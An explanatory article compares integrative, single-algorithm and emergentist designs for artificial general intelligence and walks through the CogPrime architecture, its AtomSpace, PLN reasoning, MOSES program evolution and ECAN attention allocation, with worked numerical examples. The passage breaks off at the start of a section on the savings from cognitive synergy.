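# Integrative, single-algorithm and emergentist designs for artificial general intelligence, with CogPrime as the integrative example

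## What are the three ways to design a general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a computer system that can handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks it was not programmed or trained to do. Definitions vary, and Wang and Goertzel, introducing a 2012 volume on the foundations of the field, say the exact one is still to be worked out. They describe AGI roughly as work on intelligence as a general-purpose capability that extends to fundamentally new areas. Most attempts to build such a system have followed one of three design ideas: coordinating several powerful algorithms, building everything around one algorithm, or specifying many simple interacting elements and expecting intelligence to arise from them.

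The founders of artificial intelligence wanted to build thinking machines in the 1950s. This proved hard, and during the 1970s and 1980s most of the field moved to programs for particular jobs. Pei Wang's online guide *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007, last updated February 2026) dates the renewed calls for general-purpose systems to about 2004 to 2007, and traces AGI as a research field to a book edited by Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel later published CogPrime, a design for coordinating several algorithms. The book version is over a thousand pages long.

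### Narrow AI, architectures and symbols

Narrow AI handles one kind of problem. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, cannot use its skill to play anything else. Rathi (2022), in *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, also classes AlphaZero as narrow, though it plays chess, shogi and Go, because it became strong through more than five million games against itself and cannot apply what it learned in one game to another. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, a 2022 interview, Goertzel says that AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, would have to be retrained or reworked to handle a long molecule from an alien chemistry, while a person who was good at protein folding would at least try.

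Large language models, the neural networks behind ChatGPT, don't fit this distinction well. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, classed the models of that time as narrow, but with a scope so much broader than any one person's that users often don't notice its limits. He preferred the term "closed-scope", because the models could do some of the tasks that people had given examples of on the Internet, but little that was qualitatively different. Wang notes that some researchers disagree and think AGI has already arrived. The disagreement is partly about what "general" means. If it means solving whatever humans can solve, language models seem like the right approach. If it means solving every computable problem, the model to study is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that nobody can run. Wang also describes a weaker definition, under which a general system can at least try any problem that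 it can represent.

An algorithm is a definite procedure, such as the rule a neural network uses to adjust its connections after an error. An architecture specifies which memories a system has, which algorithms read and write them, and what runs when. Any working system has both, so even a "single-algorithm" design needs an architecture.

Designs also differ in how they store knowledge. In a symbolic representation, discrete tokens stand for things and rules operate on the tokens. The fact that an apple is red might be stored as a symbol for the apple, a symbol for red, and a link between them. A neural network stores the same fact as numerical weights spread over many connections, so it can't be read off from any single place. The boundary between the two is blurry. Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller (2014) call the precise definition a subtle issue on which researchers will differ according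 to their general outlook. Goertzel pointed out on The Jim Rutt Show that a logical term can stand for a single pixel, and something that works like a symbol can form inside a neural network without anyone putting it there.

### The three designs

An integrative architecture coordinates several general algorithms that share a memory. Each algorithm is suited to a different kind of knowledge. In CogPrime, one algorithm reasons about uncertain facts, another evolves small programs, and another allocates processing time. They all work on the same weighted network of nodes and links.

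A single-algorithm design uses one learning, search or reasoning principle to produce all of intelligence. AIXI is the purest example. Its inventor, Marcus Hutter, calls the approach top-down in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) because he starts from one formal definition of intelligence and derives an essentially unique agent from it.

In an emergentist design, researchers specify simple elements and their local interactions, and expect intelligence to arise from them. In artificial life, the usual example, simulated organisms feed, compete and reproduce in a simulated world, and researchers hope that perception and thought will evolve because they help the organisms survive.

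Emergence occurs when a whole system shows structure or behaviour that nobody built into any individual part. Rathi, following the futurist Ray Kurzweil, gives a biological example. When a network of neurons receives an input, the signals among them look frenzied and random at first. After a fraction of a second, they usually settle into a stable pattern across the network, which appears to be the network's decision.

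The word "emergence" names an outcome without explaining it. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) lists reports of emergent reasoning and instruction-following in large language models, finds that convincing explanations are still missing, and cites studies that call such abilities mirages that disappear under better statistics. Much of that dispute is about whether abilities jump suddenly as models grow, a narrower question than whether anyone built them in. But it is a good reason to ask what people who report emergence measured and what they expected to see without it.

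### Goertzel's diagnosis

Emergence is also central to the case for integration. Goertzel (2012) argues in *CogPrime* that intelligence depends on certain high-level structures and dynamics that emerge across a system's whole body of knowledge. He hypothesizes that decades of good algorithms had not added up to a general intelligence because nobody had found a single algorithm that produces these structures and dynamics, and earlier attempts to combine algorithms had fitted them together in the wrong way. A combination could produce them, he argues, but only if the designer takes great care over how the parts fit.

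Goertzel expects a mature CogPrime to develop a hierarchy of concepts, a web of associations roughly aligned with that hierarchy, a model of itself that resembles the whole network in miniature, and models of itself and of others that reflect one another. These structures would form as the system pursued goals in a suitable environment, without anyone programming them in. Like the 2012 overview, *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, a peer-reviewed paper by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, makes this prediction only for a complete system that has then gone through appropriate experience and education. The OpenCog software of the time implemented only part of the design, so the prediction was untested.

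The complaint about earlier integrations predates CogPrime. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2007 chapter by Pennachin and Goertzel, rejects the obvious plan of building one module per school of AI and wiring the modules together, because the schools differ in too many ways. Pennachin and Goertzel argue that a designer needs a common knowledge representation and common dynamics, and has to re-express each school's core ideas within them. While building Novamente, their system at the time, they found that they more or less had to reinvent most of those ideas. They also thought that AI researchers had learned the wrong lesson from Japan's Fifth Generation project, an ambitious attempt at integration. Many researchers took its failure as evidence against integration, whereas Pennachin and Goertzel blamed the lack of an underlying theory of mind.

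The claim that no known algorithm suffices described the state of research in 2012, and one discovery could overturn it. The claim that earlier integrators went wrong is hard to test, because a defender can say the same of every later failure, and it is hard to see what result would count against the programme. Goertzel's main positive evidence is the brain, which he describes as an assemblage of diverse structures that evolution has fitted to one another as closely as the organs of a body. This supports the idea that a tightly integrated system can be intelligent, but it doesn't show whether engineers can do the fitting or whether some simpler system would do as well. Goertzel doesn't claim to rule out simpler systems, since he expects several workable paths to AGI and presents CogPrime as one of them.

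### How other researchers divide the field

Published classifications rarely match these three designs, mostly because their authors were asking other questions.

Pennachin and Goertzel sorted designs largely by technique, into eight categories: symbolic, symbolic with a focus on uncertainty, neural, evolutionary, artificial life, program search, embedded and integrative. Integrative designs combine elements of the others. They guessed that a different scheme would seem more natural within ten years. Seven years later, *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field (Goertzel, 2014), described designs as symbolic, emergentist, hybrid or universalist. Goertzel later explained that the first three labels come from a 2008 survey by Włodek Duch, and that he added the universalist group for work that starts from an extremely powerful algorithm, usable only with unrealistic amounts of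 computing, and tries to scale it down. AIXI belongs to this group. Neural networks, evolutionary methods and artificial life mostly count as emergentist, and OpenCog counts as hybrid.

The symbolic group has no counterpart among the three designs, because choosing to use symbols does not determine how many algorithms will operate on them. *The Artificial Scientist* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) lists a similar group, called "logicist", alongside emergentist and universalist approaches. It does not list integration as a separate approach, but it concludes that a unified or hybrid approach is necessary.

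Wang asks what each project tries to reproduce and by what route. A project may aim to reproduce the brain's structure, human behaviour, practical capability, a set of cognitive functions, or a general principle of rationality. The hybrid route builds the functions separately and then connects them, the integrated route designs the architecture first and then modules to suit it, and the unified route starts from one core technique and extends it. According to Wang, the difficulty is making different theories compatible on the hybrid route, coordinating functions on the integrated route, and making the core technique versatile enough on the unified route.

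Wang and Goertzel use the word "hybrid" differently. Goertzel's survey classes OpenCog as a hybrid, while Wang classes it as "integrated", together with Soar, a long-running model of human problem-solving. Wang's hybrid category is empty, and he has no emergentist category. His unified category includes AIXI, ChatGPT and his own reasoning system NARS, which have almost nothing in common except that each rests on one core technique.

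Rathi compares brain emulation, AIXI and integrative architectures, and recommends CogPrime. The comparison is a useful overview, but the recommendation is weak because Rathi rejects brain emulation for lack of scanning technology and AIXI's approximations for their impractical running time, then largely accepts CogPrime's abilities as described. Rathi also repeats a claim from Goertzel's earlier work that nobody had achieved abstract reasoning or complex language processing with a purely emergentist system. In 2023 Goertzel partly retracted that claim, saying that large language models are reasonably emergentist and handle complex language quite well.

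On The Jim Rutt Show in 2022, Goertzel divided designs for general intelligence by the level at which they imitate nature. At the cognitive level, the designer lists what a human mind does, finds a good algorithm for each job and gives the algorithms access to one another's internal workings, as in CogPrime. At the brain level, the designer simulates large numbers of realistic neurons and looks for patterns in their joint activity. At the chemistry level, small programs act on other programs to make new ones, and the resulting mixture evolves. The brain and chemistry levels are both emergentist. This division leaves out the single-algorithm design, and it does not treat deep neural networks as a separate route because Goertzel regarded them as only a useful component.

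A more recent scheme, from *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), classifies designs by what the designer tries to maximise. "Scale-maxing" means increasing computing power, data and model size, and "simp-maxing" means looking for the simplest model that fits. AIXI is an example of the preference for simplicity.

### Two questions, not one

The three designs do not divide the field cleanly either, because the categories rest on two separate choices. Integrative and single-algorithm designs differ in how many algorithms the designer supplies. The emergentist category concerns how much of the finished structure the designer fixes in advance and how much arises later. Every project has to make both choices. The placements below are rough judgements from published descriptions.

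| System | Algorithms supplied | Structure fixed in advance | Designs it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | One principle | Very little beyond a formula | Single-algorithm |
| NARS | One logic | Much: a formal language, inference rules, memory and control | Single-algorithm |
| GPT-4, without added tools | One core training method | The network's architecture, but not what it learns | Single-algorithm and emergentist |
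| Network Tierra, an artificial-life project | One evolutionary process | Very little | Emergentist, arguably single-algorithm |
| Soar, later versions | Several learning mechanisms | Much | Integrative |
| CogPrime | Several | Much, except the high-level structures | Integrative, with emergentist expectations |

GPT-4 shows the overlap most plainly. Wang classifies ChatGPT as relying on a single core technique, while Goertzel calls language models broadly emergentist but adds that engineers carefully design and tune the architecture, and both descriptions are right. Even AIXI could be called emergentist, since Hutter writes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that most traits of intelligence are implicit in his definition and emerge from it. But those traits follow from the mathematics of one ideal agent rather than from many interacting parts, so AIXI keeps its place in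 the table. Pennachin and Goertzel describe Hugo de Garis's plan to evolve specialised neural circuits and then assemble them into a whole mind, which has elements of all three designs.

A system can also change class. Soar's developers wanted as few distinct mechanisms as possible, and up to version 8 they used a single learning mechanism, chunking, which stores the results of problem-solving as new rules. They later added reinforcement learning and separate ways to learn facts and episodes, because they wanted the system to capture all the knowledge available to it at runtime without disrupting its work. Florka, in the 2023 conference abstract *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, takes this as a sign that single-principle systems run into unavoidable practical limits. One case is weak evidence that the limits are unavoidable, because chunking was not enough for what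 Soar's developers wanted, but another single principle might have gone further.

Goertzel has been moving in the opposite direction, toward a single algorithm. By 2022, as he told The Jim Rutt Show, he and his colleagues were looking for mathematics that would make reasoning, perception, procedure learning and other processes special cases of one more abstract algorithm. They planned to build that algorithm into the programming language of Hyperon, the ground-up redesign of OpenCog. Hyperon would then have one algorithm at the level of the language but still several cognitive processes.

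## How does CogPrime work?

CogPrime is a specification rather than a finished system. By 2012 Goertzel and his collaborators had described in detail what each algorithm should do, but they had not seen all of the algorithms work together. His argument that they would is mostly qualitative.

Goertzel says that testing PLN, the reasoning method, or MOSES, the program-learning method, in isolation may be interesting computer science but reveals little about CogPrime as a design for a thinking machine. Meaningful tests have to wait until nearly all the parts run together, which he expected to take at least dozens of expert-years.

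The core of the design has changed little since then. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) uses the name PrimeAGI for a design with the same main processes. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists the same core algorithms for Hyperon: probabilistic reasoning, evolutionary program learning, pattern mining, clustering and the spreading of attention. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes CogPrime as Hyperon's historical default but allows other designs on the same software. The longest account of the design is a two-volume book whose second volume is *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (2014), by Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller.

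### Six kinds of memory

CogPrime divides knowledge into six kinds and gives each one a process suited to it.

| Memory | What it holds | Main form of storage | Main process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarative | Facts and relations | Nodes and links with truth values | PLN, which reasons under uncertainty |
| Procedural | How to do things | Small programs | MOSES, which evolves programs, with hill-climbing for easier cases |
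| Episodic | Remembered and imagined events | Simulated scenes | An internal simulation engine |
| Sensory | Sights, sounds and body movements | A layered neural network | DeSTIN, or a similar perception system |
| Attentional | What should get processing time and memory | Importance values and association links | ECAN, which spreads an artificial currency |
| Intentional | Goals and subgoals | Nodes and links | PLN and ECAN together |

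The division is for efficiency. Goertzel accepts that one method could in principle handle all six kinds of knowledge, but he expects it to be unacceptably slow on real hardware. As evidence, he cites the decades of experience with narrow AI up to 2012 and the brain, where the cerebellum and closely linked regions have special structures for procedural knowledge.

He also admits that "one method" is hard to define. A system might store all its knowledge in formal logic and still use different search strategies for facts, skills and goals. CogPrime stores skills and scenes in their own formats but keeps facts, goals and attention in one shared network, with different algorithms working on different parts of it.

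### The AtomSpace

The shared network is the AtomSpace. In an ordinary graph, each link joins two nodes, while in a hypergraph, one link can join three or more. In the AtomSpace, a link can also point to another link, and a node can contain a whole network. Nodes and links have so much in common here that OpenCog's developers call both Atoms. *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (2020) describes the AtomSpace as a large, distributed, weighted and labelled "metagraph".

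To store the fact that cats eat mice, the system links a node for "eat" to an ordered list containing "cat" and "mouse". The order matters because reversing the list would change the meaning to "mice eat cats". Links can also point to other links, which an ordinary graph doesn't allow, and this lets the system qualify a statement. Goertzel gives the example of his own incompetence at golf. One link connects "Ben Goertzel" to "incompetent", and a second connects "golf" to that first link, which limits the claim to the context of golf.

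Some links represent relations in time, such as the prediction that someone who jumps off a cliff will be dead within five seconds. Others represent that two things tend to occur together, like happiness and smiling. Some nodes represent programs, so the system can run these Atoms as well as reason about them. The English labels in these examples are for convenience, since most Atoms would have no English name and a typical concept node would get its meaning entirely from its links.

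Each Atom can carry a truth value and an attention value. The truth value has a strength, usually a probability, and a confidence that reflects the weight of evidence. For some links the strength is a degree instead, as when a person is known to be somewhat tall. The attention value has a short-term importance, which governs processing time, and a long-term importance, which governs whether the Atom stays in memory. PLN, the logic system, works mainly on the truth values, while ECAN, the attention system, works mainly on the attention values of the same Atoms.

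CogPrime also stores knowledge both locally and globally, which Goertzel calls "glocal" memory. For an agent that has built towers from blocks and seen pictures of others, the local record of "tower", called the key, is a small cluster of Atoms. They represent the towers the agent knows best, the basic operation of piling block on block, and a few facts that sum up what towers are. The global record, called the map, is a much larger set of weakly linked images, episodes, procedures and facts. When the key becomes active, the rest of the map usually does too. If the system lost the key, it could probably rebuild it from the map with some effort, though perhaps not exactly.

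Logical reasoning works better with the key, the local form of a memory, because it needs definite statements, while attention works better with the map, the global form. Map formation moves knowledge from the global form to the local one by finding Atoms that are often important at the same time and creating a new Atom to stand for the group. Goertzel conjectures that combining the two forms will be powerful for AGI. Because maps also hold knowledge, a person who read only the explicit statements about towers would miss much of what the system knew about them.

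### PLN: reasoning with uncertain facts

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from statements that may be wrong. If an agent has seen 7 out of 10 tall towers fall, the strength of "tall towers fall" is 0.7. If it has seen 700 out of 1,000 fall, the strength is the same but the confidence is much higher.

PLN's deduction rule goes from "A is B" and "B is C" to "A is C". With certain facts, nothing more is needed. With probabilities, the system also has to allow for the As that are not Bs, because some of them may be Cs anyway. The standard formula, which Goertzel (2024) reviews in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, is:

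s_AC = s_AB·s_BC + (1 − s_AB)(s_C − s_B·s_BC)/(1 − s_B)

Here s_AB is the probability that an A is a B, and s_BC and s_AC are defined the same way. The term probabilities s_B and s_C are the fractions of objects in the relevant context that are Bs and Cs.

The formula comes from splitting the As into two groups. A share s_AB of them are Bs, and PLN assumes that these are Cs as often as Bs in general are, which gives the term s_AB·s_BC. The remaining share, 1 − s_AB, are not Bs, and PLN assumes that these are Cs as often as non-Bs in general are. PLN calculates that rate by subtracting the share of all objects that are both Bs and Cs from the share that are Cs, then dividing the result by the share that are not Bs.

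As an invented example, let A be staircases made of blocks, B sturdy structures, and C structures that hold the agent's weight. Suppose that 80% of staircases are sturdy (s_AB = 0.8) and 90% of sturdy structures hold the agent (s_BC = 0.9), while 20% of all structures are sturdy (s_B = 0.2) and 30% hold the agent (s_C = 0.3). The sturdy staircases contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the probability that a staircase holds the agent. Among structures that aren't sturdy, the share that hold the agent is (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.9)/0.8 = 0.15, so the staircases that aren't sturdy contribute 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. A staircase will therefore hold the agent with probability 0.75.

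This depends on the independence assumption that, once the system knows whether a structure is sturdy, learning that it is also a staircase gives no further information about whether it will hold. Goertzel states the assumption for objects inside B, but the second half of the formula also needs it for objects outside B.

The answer can be badly wrong if the assumption fails. Imagine 1,000 structures, of which 30 are staircases. By the figures above, 24 of the staircases are sturdy, and 20 of the 200 sturdy structures fail to hold the agent. Those 20 could all be staircases, perhaps because narrow steps tip over. If the six flimsy staircases fail too, only four of the 30 hold the agent. PLN returns 75%, but the same premises allow a true figure anywhere from about 13% to 100%.

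Goertzel calls the assumption crude and points out that other probabilistic methods make similar ones. PLN can also use a different formula, which assumes that concepts are round regions in a space of features. It divides s_AB·s_BC by the smaller of 1 and s_AB + s_BC, and gives 0.72 for the staircase. The closeness of the two answers is no evidence that either is right, because neither formula includes any information about how staircases in particular fail.

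PLN calculates confidence separately. When the term probabilities are very uncertain, Goertzel approximates the confidence of a deduction by multiplying the confidences of its premises. A conclusion drawn from ten premises, each with a confidence of 0.9, would then have a confidence of about 0.35. Confidence falls quickly as arguments get longer, so it makes sense that PLN's search procedures favour short ones.

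Term probabilities are also awkward because they depend on context. Cats are more common than hydrogen atoms among the things people deal with every day, but not in the universe as a whole. An agent therefore has to know which context it is reasoning in before it can apply the deduction formula properly, and it has to infer most of these probabilities rather than observe them.

PLN performs induction by reversing a conditional probability with Bayes' rule and then applying deduction. Suppose the agent has looked only at sturdy structures and found that 12% of them are staircases. If 20% of all structures are sturdy and 3% are staircases, Bayes' rule gives 0.12 × 0.2/0.03 = 0.8 as the share of staircases that are sturdy. The deduction then runs as before. PLN handles abduction, which links two things because they share a property, by a similar reversal. Geisweiller and Yusuf count dozens of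 PLN rules, including rules that build general statements directly from observations.

*Probabilistic Logic Networks*, by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, justifies the use of probability partly by a theorem of Richard Cox. The theorem shows that any measure of plausibility with a few common-sense properties must be ordinary probability, possibly on a different scale. One of these properties is that a statement becomes less plausible as its negation becomes more plausible. The theorem is a good reason to use probability, but it doesn't support the independence assumption, which PLN adds for convenience. Goertzel and colleagues acknowledge that they build on probability theory and add such heuristics where the theory offers no practical method.

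PLN also has to choose which inference to make next, since the formulas don't determine this. In backward chaining, it starts with the statement it needs to evaluate and lists pairs of rules and stored facts that could produce it. It estimates each pair's chance of success from similar past inferences, then tries the promising ones, which may require further inferences. Ten options at each of five steps give 100,000 possible chains, and the designers wanted PLN to cope with billions of premises. If no option looks promising, CogPrime is designed to call on another process, such as MOSES or the simulation engine. Goertzel calls this cooperation cognitive synergy.

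### MOSES: evolving small programs

CogPrime represents skills as programs in Combo, a small language closely related to LISP. A Combo program might make an agent walk to a block, pick it up and put it on another block. Goertzel reports that useful procedures in virtual worlds generally have short Combo versions if the language provides suitable basic actions.

Finding such a program is hard because the number of possibilities grows so quickly. With ten available instructions, there are ten billion sequences of length ten. For easier problems CogPrime uses hill-climbing: it makes a small change, keeps the change if the program improves, and restarts from a random point when it gets stuck. For harder problems it uses MOSES, short for meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search, which works in a loop:

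1. MOSES takes one program as a starting point. It may be trivial, or it may come from a similar problem.
2. It rewrites the program in a standard form. "Step forward 2, then step forward 3" becomes "step forward 5", for instance.
3. It identifies places where the program could vary, such as an instruction to add, remove or replace, and generates a population of variants.
4. It tests each variant and gives it a score for how well it does the job, with a penalty for length.
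5. It builds a statistical model of the choices that the high-scoring variants have in common and uses the model to produce new variants, which it tests in turn.
6. It keeps the best programs, chooses one of them as a new starting point and returns to step 2, until a program is good enough or the time runs out.

MOSES rewrites programs into a standard form in step 2 because two programs can look different but do exactly the same thing. If it treated them as different, it would learn little from their scores about programs it hadn't tried. Goertzel considers some powerful form of this rewriting essential.

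MOSES differs from ordinary genetic programming mainly in its use of the model in step 5. Ordinary genetic programming produces new programs by randomly altering and recombining good ones. Suppose nine of the ten best programs put down a block before trying to climb. MOSES can then make that order common in the next batch, whereas random recombination might break it up. The statistics can be misleading if the best early programs share a feature by accident, so the search still needs varied programs.

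Goertzel says there is significant evidence that MOSES is dramatically more effective than genetic programming on relevant classes of problems, but that it needs more evaluation on complex and difficult ones. Those problems matter most for a general intelligence, since hill-climbing can handle many of the simple ones.

### ECAN: deciding what gets attention

An AtomSpace with millions of Atoms allows far more inferences than any computer can make. CogPrime narrows these down with Economic Attention Networks (ECAN), which treat importance as a currency. Short-term importance (STI) determines how much processing an Atom gets now, and long-term importance (LTI) determines whether it is worth keeping in memory. Goertzel says ECAN uses two values because computers, unlike brains, separate processing from memory.

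Currency spreads along association links. ECAN learns these links by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens the link between two Atoms when they are often important at the same time. The Atoms with the most STI make up the "attentional focus", and the system does most of its reasoning about them.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agent's goal is to get a ball from a high ledge. The Atom for the goal has 100 units of STI, "steps" has 10, "ladder" has 12 and "paint" has 10. In each cycle, the goal Atom passes on a fifth of its STI, divided according to the strength of its links: 0.6 to "steps", 0.3 to "ladder" and 0.1 to "paint".

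| Atom | STI before | Transfer | STI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the ball | 100 | −20 | 80 |
| Steps | 10 | +12 | 22 |
| Ladder | 12 | +6 | 18 |
| Paint | 10 | +2 | 12 |
| Total | 132 | 0 | 132 |

If the focus had room for only two Atoms, it would contain the goal and the ladder before the transfer, and the goal and the steps afterwards. The calculation involves no logic. "Steps" gained importance only because it had a strong link to the goal. That link may be strong because the agent had recently watched someone climb a staircase.

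If the agent builds some steps and they collapse, the Atoms for that particular structure lose most of their STI and drop out of the focus, so the system stops spending time on them. They can keep a high LTI, so the agent can recall the failure later. The design also has a very-long-term value, which marks Atoms for saving to disk when the system needs the space in working memory. If the steps hold, currency flows back from the Atoms for the success to the procedures and concepts that contributed to it, which makes the system more likely to use them again.

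Goertzel says that ECAN alone is a very simple process, much like spreading activation in a neural network. It can associate ladders with ledges, but it can't infer why they are related. Better guidance depends on links that PLN and other processes create. He also wants the focus to be small, citing the estimate that human short-term memory holds about seven items. When only a few Atoms are important at once, the groups that map formation turns into new Atoms stay simple enough to reason about.

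### Simulation and perception

For episodic memory, CogPrime would run an internal simulated world, where the agent could replay something it had seen or try out an action before taking it. Goertzel argues that an artificial mind may as well use such a simulation, because an ordinary laptop can run a reasonable Newtonian simulation of everyday events, which the brain can't do accurately. He doesn't claim that brains work this way. CogPrime could also adopt better simulation engines as others developed them.

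The simulator can run almost any scene, so the system has to decide which scenes are worth running and when, and then extract useful facts from the results. Goertzel believed he had a workable design for this, but by 2012 his team had tested it only in fairly simple cases with virtual pets. The results are also only as accurate as the simulated physics. If the blocks in the simulator don't slip, the agent will learn nothing from it about slippery blocks.

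CogPrime handles raw perception separately because Goertzel was not confident that its general algorithms could process large amounts of sensory data in real time. In a virtual world, the software can report directly that there is a red block at a certain position, but a robot has to work this out from camera images. For this task he proposed DeSTIN, a deep learning system whose lower layers detect small patterns in space and time and whose higher layers combine them. He presents DeSTIN as one of several suitable systems. By 2020, *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* described this part of OpenCog more generally, as deep neural networks for language, vision and sound.

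DeSTIN would help with movement too. Goertzel doubts that Combo is a good way to describe how a robot's fingers should close around a cup. A learned network could control the fingers, and a Combo program could call it as a single action, "pick up the cup", within a longer plan.

The simplest way to connect the two systems is to treat DeSTIN as a black box that turns camera images into a list of objects. Goertzel expected this to work reasonably well, but thought robust robotics would need links between the internal nodes of both networks. Expectations could then influence perception, so an agent looking for a block under a cloth could interpret a vague bump differently. His team's early robot experiments used only a crude connection, and he expected surprises when they tested the tighter version.

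### The rule that connects them

The algorithms meet in a rule that Goertzel calls a cognitive schematic:

Context ∧ Procedure → Goal, with probability p

The schematic means that if this context holds and the agent carries out this procedure, it will achieve this goal with probability p. The schematic is a set of Atoms, so PLN can reason about it and ECAN can raise or lower its importance. It resembles the if-then rules of older architectures such as Soar, but every schematic has an uncertain truth value, and some of its parts may be missing.

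Much of CogPrime's goal-directed thinking consists of filling in a missing context, procedure or goal. Goertzel illustrates this with a virtual dog. When its owner says "fetch" and there is a stick nearby, the dog knows the context and the goal but lacks a procedure, so MOSES searches for one. When the dog wants food and knows that begging has worked before, it needs a context in which begging is likely to succeed, and PLN can infer that a friendly person should be present. The dog may also notice that other dogs often head towards food, and PLN can then create the subgoal of following them.

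In other cases all three parts are known and the system has to estimate p. To judge whether asking Bob for food will work, the dog can look back at earlier requests. If it has only asked Bob for toys, it can reason from the similarity between asking for toys and asking for food. If it has never asked Bob for anything but has often got food from Jim, it can consider how similar the two men are. It can also simulate the request several times and count the successes. Each method relies on a different kind of similarity, and any of them could mislead the dog. For example, Bob may be willing to give it toys but not food.

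Programmers set CogPrime's top-level goals. For a robot in a preschool, Goertzel suggests pleasing the teacher, learning new things and protecting the robot's body. ECAN divides currency among these goals, and each goal can pass some of it to subgoals.

CogPrime also has to divide time among its algorithms. It keeps a record of its own activity and looks for patterns in it. If forming new concepts has helped with similar tasks before, the processes that form concepts get more of the currency used to allocate time. CogPrime can therefore get better at choosing its methods, but only after it has built up useful experience, which a new system lacks.

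### One task from goal to action

In 2012, the OpenCog team was working on tasks in a game world inspired by Minecraft, one of which was building steps to reach a high object. The agent was supposed to watch another character build steps, then realise that steps might help in a different situation. The walk-through below applies CogPrime's processes to that task, with invented details and numbers. It presents the processes in a tidy order, but Goertzel expects them to run in practice as a network of interlocking events.

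The agent is standing below a ledge three blocks high, with a ball on top and loose blocks on the floor. It can climb one block at a time. In a game, the software reports the objects directly, while on a robot DeSTIN would identify them. CogPrime then represents the scene in the AtomSpace, with Atoms for the ball, the ledge, the blocks and their positions.

The teacher asks for the ball. Language-processing software turns the sentence into Atoms, and PLN connects "give the teacher the ball" to the built-in goal of pleasing the teacher. Getting the ball becomes a subgoal. ECAN gives it currency, which spreads to related Atoms, including the memory of another character climbing steps to reach an apple on a wall.

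PLN now checks whether that episode applies. The object and the place are different, but in both cases something desirable is too high to reach, so PLN forms a schematic: when an object is too high to reach, building steps leads to getting it. To estimate p, PLN uses its earlier deduction that a block staircase will hold the agent with probability 0.75. Suppose the agent gets the ball 80% of the time when the staircase holds, and never when it collapses. Then p = 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Jumping has a p of 0.05. Asking a tall person might have a p of 0.9, but there is no tall person in the room, so the context for that schematic isn't met.

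The agent still needs a program for "build steps". Hill-climbing might be enough to find one, and if it isn't, CogPrime uses MOSES. An early candidate piles all the blocks into a single column, which the agent can't climb. A better one builds a column of one block next to a column of two, leaving one more step up to the ledge. The simulation engine tests the candidates, and MOSES gives higher scores to short programs that work. If the best one succeeds in 14 of 20 simulated attempts, PLN has new evidence for p, roughly in line with its first estimate.

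Action selection then compares the available schematics and chooses the steps. The agent runs the program, which calls on lower-level routines to walk, grip and place blocks. If the taller column falls over because the floor is uneven, PLN lowers its estimate for steps on uneven ground, the Atoms for the failed structure drop out of the focus, and the agent tries again on a flat patch of floor. When it gets the ball, currency flows back to the procedure and the concepts that helped, and the system's confidence in the successful schematic rises.

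A programmer could write a short script that builds steps whenever an object is too high, and Goertzel admits that narrow programs can do such tasks much more simply. He cares about whether general learning methods can find the solution with very little feedback. The same project therefore included a harder version, in which there is nothing to build steps from. An agent that had only memorised "build steps" would be stuck, but one that understood why steps work would look for another way to get higher, such as a ladder, or ask someone tall.

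Goertzel's own walk-through uses a more creative request: "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before." In his story, the agent gives extra currency to a process that blends concepts, which produces many useless combinations but also the idea of a "car man" with four wheels, a torso, arms and a head. The agent uses inference and simulated reactions to guess what the teacher will think of it. After a few false starts, it builds the figure, asks whether the teacher likes it, and gives its name when the teacher asks what it is.

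Goertzel argues that a system capable of this would not be far from adult human-level intelligence, because it would already have all the basic components and interactions. The story can't support that conclusion, since it assumes at every stage that the right process produces something useful in a reasonable time. PLN has to find the relevant episode among everything the agent remembers, and the blending process has to produce "car man" before it fills the AtomSpace with useless concepts. Goertzel says that without help from one another, CogPrime's algorithms would succumb to combinatorial explosion.

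## Why should several algorithms achieve together what none achieves alone?

In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) proposed cognitive synergy as a principle for any general intelligence that has to run on feasible hardware, not only for CogPrime. He argued that such a system needs a different method of creating knowledge for each kind of memory, with connections that let each method help the others get past their explosions. In *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Monroe describe an explosion as high entropy among a process's choices, meaning that the process has many options and little reason to prefer any of them.

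Goertzel spread the argument over several works. In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose search explodes. The number of possible proofs, programs or plans multiplies with every added step, and a method that assumes nothing about its subject has little basis for skipping any of them.
2. Different kinds of knowledge allow different shortcuts. An evolutionary search can learn which program fragments tend to work, for example, and a simulation can show that a stack of blocks falls over without deriving it from rules.
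3. The processes therefore tend to get stuck on different problems, and a stuck process can pass its problem to one that isn't stuck.
4. Passing the problem over and translating the answer back often costs much less than carrying on alone.
5. So a system that couples these processes tightly can afford a general intelligence that none of them could afford alone.

Goertzel gives an example of one algorithm passing a problem to another. A robot in a preschool has to judge whether Bob, a new playmate, will become a regular visitor. PLN, the reasoning method, tries every promising inference but reaches no confident conclusion. The system then gives MOSES, the program-learning method, lists of people who did and didn't become regular visitors, and MOSES searches for a procedure that separates the two groups. It might find that older men in ties tend not to come back. If Bob is an older man in a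 tuxedo, the rule doesn't strictly apply to him, but PLN can extend it by reasoning that a tuxedo is similar formal dress.

Hardly anyone disputes that general search leads to a combinatorial explosion, and the success of specialised algorithms in narrow AI supports the claim that they provide shortcuts. The weak point in the argument is the overhead of passing problems from one algorithm to another. By 2012, Goertzel's team had proved no theorems about the synergies between algorithms and had observed them only in simple cases.

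### How much a second process can save

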